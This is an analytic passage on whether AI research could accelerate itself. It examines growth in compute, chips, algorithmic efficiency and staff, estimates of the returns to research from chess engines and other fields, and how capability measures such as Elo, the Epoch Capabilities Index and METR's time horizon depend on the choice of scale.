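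However, we cannot infer the growth exponent for AI from history, because Kremer's and Roodman's estimates combine the returns to research with the way people, land and income affected one another. AI development has no equivalent of a population living at subsistence on fixed land. If r were 0.5 in both cases, the farming economy, with s = 3, would have rs = 1.5 and grow hyperbolically. For AI researchers on fixed compute, s would be 1 and rs would be 0.5, so with λ = 1 efficiency would grow linearly.

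## Measured growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency and research staff

Exponential progress can come from a self-sustaining loop or from inputs that grow exponentially. Telling the two apart requires knowing how fast the inputs to AI research have grown. Researchers can estimate compute from chip sales, power use and published training details. They cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, and they rely mostly on press reports to estimate research staff.

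### Training compute

The usual measure of training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, some developers publish this number, and Epoch AI estimates it for other models from the hardware and training time, or from the number of updates made to the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is that the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

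Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. At 5-fold a year, compute doubles about every five months. Over five years, the low end of the interval compounds to about 1,000-fold growth and the high end to about 7,800-fold. For notable AI models of all kinds, Our World in Data gives a rate of 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

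The most recent part of the trend is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute so far, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Grok 4, an earlier record holder released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The largest known training run therefore less than doubled in 14 months, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have increased it more than sixfold. Growth may have slowed, but a larger run could easily be missing from the data because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

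### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

All training, experiments and everyday use of AI draw on the same worldwide supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* totals different makes of chip in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and chips in use often run below their peak speed. Growth rates are more reliable than levels because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

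By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Fewer were operating, since chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation lags sales by one quarter, and 12 million if it lags by two.

These totals are stocks, amounts that exist at a given moment. Quarterly chip sales are a flow, an amount added over a period. If quarterly sales stayed at their present level, the stock would still grow, but linearly, so its percentage growth would fall every year.

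In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because the data ended before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

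Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher, at 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI fitted a single exponential to quarterly sales since 2022, which averaged the surge with the slower growth that followed. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average a little over 3.3 times a year. A single exponential can therefore fit a period reasonably well even when the growth rate more than halves during it.

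When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes years to slow to the same rate. Suppose sales have long grown sixfold a year and then slow to 2.5-fold. Over the next three years the stock grows by factors of 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6, because it is still small compared with the new sales. The measured figures look similar. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026.

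### Experiments, training runs and customers

Leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the global stock has grown. OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, is the only one to have disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster than its power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in those two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion from power to compute assumes the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales.

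The figures for other companies are less certain. Google DeepMind had between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending is only a rough guide to the quantity of compute, however, since the rental price of a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

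Only part of this compute goes into research. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving customers. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, so its compute grew more slowly than the company's total. If its 2024 share had been 70%, for example, a fourfold rise in total compute would have increased research and development compute less than threefold.

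Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other AI companies. A model's training compute is therefore a poor measure of the compute used for the experiments behind it. By cutting back on experiments, a company could enlarge its biggest training run for a while without buying any chips. Training compute would then keep growing while research slowed.

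Leading companies also cannot expand their compute faster than the global stock indefinitely. Epoch AI imagines two companies that together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. They would use about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling every year would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from a level that may already be $1 trillion a year. Such spending would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, which is the economic feedback loop in the models of Davidson and colleagues. Without that acceleration, compute would still grow, but more slowly.

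### The capacity to run AI systems

If AI systems make up the research workforce, the relevant input is inference compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing speed grew 2.6 times. Much of the difference comes from newer chips. An agent produces its output one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory for each token, so faster memory and better connections between chips can help as much as faster arithmetic.

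Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, and not all of the increase goes to research. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so AI researchers have to compete with paying customers for chips. The figure also assumes that the model stays the same. If companies switch to larger models that cost more to run, the number of agents the chips can support will grow more slowly than 4.6 times a year.

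### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Nobody can count algorithmic efficiency as one counts chips. Researchers infer it from the part of AI progress that compute does not explain, much as economists infer total factor productivity from the output growth that labour and capital do not explain. Since effective compute is training compute times efficiency,

growth factor of A = growth factor of effective compute / growth factor of training compute

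If models improved in a year as much as they would have from 15 times more compute alone, but training compute grew only fivefold, then algorithmic efficiency tripled.

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. Researchers collect many models with known scores, dates and training compute, and estimate how the score rises with compute among models from the same period. They then estimate how much less compute a newer model needs for the same score. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) applied this method to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

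That estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end in 2023. Developers have since gained a great deal from later stages of training, which use feedback on a model's attempts at tasks. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 10 a year. Over three years, the three rates compound to 27-fold, 43-fold and 1,000-fold gains.

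The rise from 3 to 10 in these figures does not show that efficiency growth is accelerating, because the figures cover different years and count different things as progress. Evidence of acceleration would be convincing only if one method, applied to the same kind of model and the same measure of performance, gave a higher growth rate for recent years than for earlier ones.

A residual also includes every error in the quantities used to calculate it. Suppose that a developer uses twice as much compute as outsiders believe, perhaps because it trained its model on text that took a larger model a lot of compute to generate. Efficiency then appears twice as high as it is. Spread over ten years, this error raises the estimated annual growth factor by only 7%, but over a single year it doubles that factor. Estimates for the most recent period, which would show any new acceleration, are therefore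 the least reliable. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve.

Measuring the training time needed to reach one fixed result avoids the need for a residual. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and its prediction error is a poor guide to the skills that developers now care about.

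The efficiency of running models has improved at even more varied rates. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and competition also lower prices, so price is an imperfect measure of A. Still, the decline suggests that R = HA, which assumes that the efficiency of running AI researchers rises exactly in step with training efficiency, may underestimate R for some tasks.

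### Gains that appear only at scale

A single number for efficiency growth implies that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from a published estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and tried to identify the innovations responsible for it.

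They began with ablations, experiments that remove one innovation from a model and measure how much extra compute the model then needs to reach the same prediction error. At small scale, the innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. They estimated from other publications that the untested innovations multiplied this gain by less than 10. The combined gain was therefore less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

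Gundlach and colleagues next trained models at a range of sizes to compare transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. As compute rose, the transformers' error fell faster than the LSTMs', so their advantage grew with scale. Most of the other innovations they studied showed little such effect. When they extrapolated the results to the largest models of the period, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers.

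A simple calculation shows how an old invention can look like continuing progress. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. If the designs perform equally at C = 1, the old one needs C^(b/a) units of compute to match what the new one does with C. The efficiency gain is then

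C^(b/a − 1)

With b/a = 1.25, the gain is 10-fold at C = 10,000 and 100-fold at C = 100 million. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold each year would record an efficiency gain of 50% a year from this one invention, without discovering anything new.

Some of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from using older inventions at larger scale, and that part would stop immediately if compute stopped growing. For example, if measured efficiency tripled every year and larger scale accounted for a factor of 1.5, new ideas contributed only a factor of 2. This matters for the case that interests theorists most, in which AI systems improve algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Past efficiency growth took place while compute was rising rapidly, so it probably overstates what the same research would have achieved with fixed compute.

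How much it overstates is unclear. A company that stopped at today's scale would keep the full benefit of earlier inventions, and a new invention as important as the transformer would still bring a large gain at once. But such an invention could be harder to find if its advantage is slight in the small experiments that researchers can run in large numbers. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated their LSTM results well beyond the sizes they trained, so the 6,930 figure is less certain than the small-scale findings.

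If one architecture from 2017 accounts for most of a decade's gain, as these results suggest, algorithmic progress has been much less even than a steady threefold growth rate implies. Some of its apparent smoothness would then come from the smooth growth of compute.

### Better data

The residual includes data as well as algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains much of what others credit to algorithms. The basic architecture of language models has changed fairly little since the first large transformers, while developers have become far better at filtering text from the web and at generating useful text with existing models. Comparing an old model with a new one combines the effects of data and algorithms, because the new model nearly always has better data. The comparison of public datasets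 and architectures that Patel describes also supports this view.

Efficiency gains from better data are still real, since a developer that reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute saves the same amount whether it changed the architecture or the training text. But data improvements could behave differently in a feedback loop. Filtering is limited by how much bad text there is to remove. Synthetic data could strengthen the loop, because better models produce better training text for later models, but generating it uses compute that the final training run's total leaves out. Part of the apparent efficiency gain would then come from moving compute out of the final training run and into data generation.

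Ho and colleagues' analysis only loosely matches this account. Cunningham and colleagues note that it suggests most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from a given amount of data, which would make a shortage of text less serious. Millidge's claim is about the quality of the text itself. Training old and new architectures on both old and new datasets, at several scales, would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data.

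### Research staff

According to Epoch AI's figures, staff numbers are growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year at OpenAI, doubling every 16 months, and by a factor of 3 a year at Anthropic, doubling in less than eight months. Even the number of employees is uncertain, because market research firms have reported about twice as many people at OpenAI since the end of 2023 as the press reports that Epoch AI uses.

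Headcount is also a loose measure of research effort because it includes people in sales, law and customer support, whose share tends to rise as a company gains customers. If a company triples its staff while the proportion doing research falls from a half to a third, its research staff only doubles. One company's headcount can also grow without adding researchers to the field, as when a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic.

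Other changes work in the opposite direction. Companies pay contractors, who may not appear in staff totals, to write training examples and check answers. Researchers with more chips can test more ideas, and researchers now give much of their work to AI agents. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. Usage is a poor measure of how much the agents contribute, but if they contribute a lot, research effort is growing faster than headcount.

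The production function from the theory of bottlenecks is one way to combine staff and experimental compute into a measure of research effort. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights, effort is the square root of the product of the two. If staff grows by a factor of 1.7 a year and experimental compute by a factor of 3, effort grows by a factor of about 2.3. Depending on the weights, that factor can range from 1.7, with all the weight on staff, to 3, with all of it on compute. No public data settle the weights, so research effort would be uncertain even with perfect counts of people and chips.

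### Exponential growth without AI feedback

Training compute has grown close to exponentially over the long run, and the installed stock of chips, the compute of leading companies and their staff have all multiplied from year to year. The flow of new chips has also grown exponentially since 2024, though much more slowly than in 2023, and none of these inputs has grown linearly.

Under these conditions, Jones's model predicts exponential progress for any constant value of r, even if AI contributes nothing to research. An ordinary research field with a rapidly growing budget would therefore produce the steady exponential progress seen over the past decade.

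The slowdown in new chips could make the feedback easier to detect. Suppose research effort has been quadrupling each year and efficiency tripling. If effort instead grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the returns to research, r, stayed the same, efficiency growth would eventually fall to a factor of about 2.1 a year. If efficiency kept tripling anyway, either r would have risen or an uncounted input, such as the work of AI systems, would have made up the difference.

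## Statistical estimates of the returns to research

With fixed compute, whether AI progress fizzles or explodes depends mainly on r, the returns to research. Nobody can yet observe r in a field where AI does all the research, so researchers estimate it from periods when people did the work. This assumes that a given amount of effort has the same effect whether people or AI supply it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

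The simplest estimate needs only two growth rates. Start with Jones's equation in the form g_A = δR^λ A^(−β), take logarithms and differentiate with respect to time:

rate of change of ln(g_A) = λg_R − βg_A

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left-hand side is zero. Then λg_R = βg_A, and

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The growth rates in this formula are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

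The ratio misestimates r when efficiency growth is not constant. By the first equation, βg_A is larger than λg_R when efficiency growth is slowing, so the ratio overstates r, and it understates r when efficiency growth is speeding up.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this ratio with estimates from more careful methods. For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had obtained 0.32 from the same data by assuming that λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 when they fitted Jones's equation with random fluctuations added.

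These three figures agree well, but they all assume that research drives productivity, which the data barely support. Productivity and research input both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to tell what either would have done without the other. The 66 yearly observations are worth only about three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. The fit could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. An estimate of 0.25 is therefore useful only to someone who already accepts the assumption for other reasons.

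### The detailed record of a chess engine

Much better data are available for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest and publish the results. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, treating about 99 points on the Elo rating scale as equivalent to a doubling of computing time. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and a daily series for effort.

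In 2020 the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and efficiency jumped. The statistical model therefore had to allow for rare large jumps as well as ordinary fluctuations. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Efficiency in chess grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of r. The ratio overstates r when efficiency growth is slowing, and the fitted λ and β imply that it was slowing by roughly 15% a year. Using only the two averages would therefore place chess far above the threshold for hyperbolic growth, while the estimate from the full record is slightly below it.

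An r of 0.83 is still compatible with very fast growth. If an AI workforce with fixed compute followed the fitted equation, the growth exponent p would be 1 + 0.39 − 0.48, or about 0.92, and efficiency would grow with roughly the twelfth power of time. The estimate of r is only about one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out hyperbolic growth.

Chess is the only field in the study where the data themselves give reasonable evidence that effort matters. If effort had no effect, a model that includes it would fit this much better only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the measurements and used it to predict the rest. It assigned the later measurements a probability about 16 times as high as a model without effort did, which they consider a slight advantage.

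Two problems remain. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would partly cause effort instead of the other way round. The measure of effort also counts experiments, so it is of little use for estimating what extra thinking could achieve with a fixed number of experiments.

### Fields with a single growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field.

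| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Simple ratio | Estimated r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

One growth rate cannot determine the several unknowns in Jones's equation, so the method was Bayesian. It started with a broad prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on the single figure available. In every field the result lies between the simple ratio and the prior median of 1. The method gives a sensible idea of the uncertainty, but it cannot test whether Jones's equation fits the field.

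In chess, where the ratio could be checked, it was too high by a factor of almost three. If the ratio for computer vision were too high by the same factor, r would be about 0.5.

Only SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, have an interval entirely above 1. Their two-year doubling time is a rough inference from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware.

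The estimate of r also depends on how research effort is measured. For a chess engine, effort could mean the work of people developing leading engines or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower measure usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate because its data are better, although the other four estimates are all above 1. The computer vision estimate concerns the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Epoch AI points out that neither measures the efficiency of running AI systems.

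*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, uses a default r of 1.25, a rough average of these software estimates. It allows its diminishing-returns parameter to vary about tenfold, so r also varies about tenfold when λ is fixed.

### Estimates for language models

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, measuring effort by published papers. Their central estimate was 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, according to a comparison by Tadepalli. For computer vision they got 1.26, a little below the earlier figure.

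They also tried measuring effort inside a company. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending, and took 1.1 as the growth rate of efficiency. The estimate is then

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

For the same technology, one measure of effort therefore puts r at nearly 2 and the other puts it just below 1.

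Economic theory supports weighting inputs by spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. The growth of effort is then the spending-weighted average of the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Companies do not publish their spending shares. An alternative is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending, but no suitable price index exists, and the price of compute falls while wages do not.

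In their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year. Efficiency also triples, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. This is a convenient benchmark, but it does not establish that r is exactly 1 for AI research. The next table shows how r changes with the two growth rates.

| Efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort quadruples |
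|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

All three efficiency rates have some support. The lowest is an estimate for pretraining at small scale, the middle one is the standard estimate for pretraining, and the highest is the 2026 estimate for the whole training process. If effort triples each year, the shape of growth depends on which rate is used. With AI doing all the research on fixed compute and λ = 1, efficiency would grow more slowly than linearly under the lowest estimate, exponentially under the middle one and hyperbolically under the highest. In the middle row, the uncertainty about effort is large enough that r could be above or below 1.

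### The 2026 estimates

Tadepalli made the most recent estimate, in October 2026, and tried to measure the kind of efficiency that matters for running AI researchers. His main source uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to infer the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better hardware, that compute fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because this figure comes from few models over a short period, he combined it with three estimates based on training and got a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92, or a factor of 2.5 a year.

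Staff at leading companies grew at about 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Dividing each of his four sources by the same staff growth shows where much of that uncertainty comes from:

| Source of the efficiency figure | Growth rate of efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run models | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Compute needed for pretraining | 0.99 | 1.2 |
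| Computer vision | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Pretraining gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The figure in the last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. It is probably too low for research on fixed compute, but if past gains came mainly from growing scale, the other three figures are too high.

The denominator also leaves out experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill's figures give a combined growth rate of 1.15 for OpenAI, and if effort had grown at that rate, the central estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. The staff data begin in late 2022, while the main efficiency source covers only April 2024 to November 2025, so the periods do not match.

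In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, where capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. He estimated the return for capability from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. He first estimated how much research work consists of long tasks. He then calculated how quickly a growing time horizon would shrink the share of research that only people can do, counting only the growth due to better software. His central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

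Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, the efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of cases, and both returns were above 1 in 49%. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. A more reliable result is that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

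### Can researchers replace compute?

An r above 1 would not be enough if research also needed experiments that a fixed stock of chips could not supply. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how easily labour can replace compute by looking at how four companies responded to changing prices. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is high:

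ln(compute / staff) = constant + σ ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this is right, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop a software-only acceleration as long as r was above 1.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must grow with the company's largest training runs, so the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which labour cannot replace experiments at all.

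The same history can support both answers because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 380 times as much per researcher. This gives σ = 2.58. But if the largest training run grew a thousandfold over the same period, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of that run's compute now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs 0.38 times as many per researcher. A hundredfold rise in price has reduced use by a factor of only 2.6, which gives a σ of about 0.2.

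The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of experiments constant in the second version, and they accept that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to use total staff numbers instead of research staff numbers and estimate many of the wages. In 2026 both joined Cunningham and other economists in describing these findings as inconclusive.

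### Reasons for expecting r to be above or below 1

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, think the evidence favours an r above 1 at present. They cite the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and preliminary work by Epoch AI, which found r to be at least as high for language models. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution, and most programmers do not invent algorithms.

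They then raise their estimate for two reasons. Gains from fine-tuning, scaffolding and faster running multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might increase r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly don't measure, might increase it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Such values would be in line with others in computing, since Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

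These upward adjustments are judgements, and they apply to estimates based on pretraining. Using them on newer figures for the whole training process would count some gains twice.

Forethought also adjusts its estimate down a lot, to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period when compute was growing. Each increase in scale let researchers try new methods, so they could keep finding easy improvements. With the stock of chips fixed, the easy improvements might run out sooner. The adjusted range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so it hardly favours either outcome.

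Chan and colleagues share this concern, and it makes Epoch AI cautious too. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which may mean that better hardware makes better software possible. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with a software-only singularity but are not strong evidence for one.

Ho and Whitfill calculated how large the effect could be. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, raising AI labour alone by a given percentage increases effort by only a third as much as raising both inputs by that percentage. Their estimate of 1.89 then falls to about 0.6, and the 0.96 from OpenAI's data falls to about 0.3. The reduction would be smaller, and could disappear, if better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments.

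They identify other errors that could push the estimates either way. A count of language papers misses relevant work in other fields. The transformer, for example, uses connections between layers that researchers had developed for computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and compute likewise leaves out the academic research it draws on. Academic inputs probably grow more slowly, so including them would raise r. A single average growth rate for output assumes steady progress, so it would hide any acceleration from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

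Their deeper objection is to using Jones's equation far outside the conditions economists designed it for. It describes economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an automated research workforce could grow by orders of magnitude. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so it implies that infinitely many of them would make infinite progress immediately. In reality, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Some of the fits already look unrealistic. For SAT solvers, the central estimate of λ is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than quadruples the pace of progress.

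### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data has little left to offer, and they propose three kinds of experiment:

- Train old and new algorithms on controlled datasets to find out how much of software progress comes from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make.
- Test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones.

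The second would measure directly what Whitfill and Wu had to infer from prices. It could also avoid the problem with the chess data, because a randomly assigned budget does not depend on how promising a team's ideas are. The third would cost the most, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

The differences in budget would have to be large. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if σ is 1 and 46% if σ is 2. Ordinary variation between teams could easily hide the gaps between these results. A tenfold increase in labour would make the possible values of σ much easier to tell apart.

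Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment is rarely practical, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, and a doubling is too small a change to distinguish well between possible values of σ. But the answers could still indicate how much weight to give each input, which is one of the main unknowns in measuring the growth of research effort.

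## Trends in measured AI capability

If AI is already speeding up its own development, AI systems should be improving faster than before. Researchers can check this using test results, without estimating research effort or algorithmic efficiency, but the shape of a capability curve depends on the scale they choose.

### Chess and the choice of scale

The ratings of the best chess programs have risen roughly linearly. Ord points out that the same progress is exponential on another natural scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of about 120 points doubles those odds. Suppose a program gains 120 points a year on an opponent that never improves, and ignore draws:

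| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off below 100%. All three are equally correct descriptions of the same program.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one ability number, much like a chess rating. Epoch AI also estimates the difficulty of each benchmark, and a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve as its ECI rises. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The number of points gained per year therefore means little by itself, but a change in that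 number indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, a steady gain of 10 points a year would be linear growth in the ECI and about fourfold annual growth in the time horizon. If the pace rose to 20 points a year, the time horizon would grow about 16-fold each year.

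Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its capability scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that any unit of AI capability can always represent the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of extra heat. If Lewis is right, the question of whether growth is exponential has an answer only for a particular measure, not for AI capability as such.

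### What survives a change of scale

If a measure A goes to infinity at a finite date, so does log A. For instance, the logarithm of the hyperbola 1/(t*−t) is −log(t*−t), which also goes to infinity at t*. Labels such as linear, exponential and super-exponential, however, depend on the scale. A double exponential is super-exponential, for example, but its logarithm is an ordinary exponential.

Ord's result applies to measures he calls "similar", meaning that if either one grows without bound, the other must too. Playing strength is similar to Elo rating in this sense, but not to the share of games won, which cannot pass 100%.

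A sudden change of pace is easier to detect than a coming blow-up, and it also depends little on the choice of scale. If the slope of a curve doubles at some date without a jump in level, it also doubles at that date on any other smooth scale. But a change of scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Task length is measured in human working time, a unit that people can interpret.

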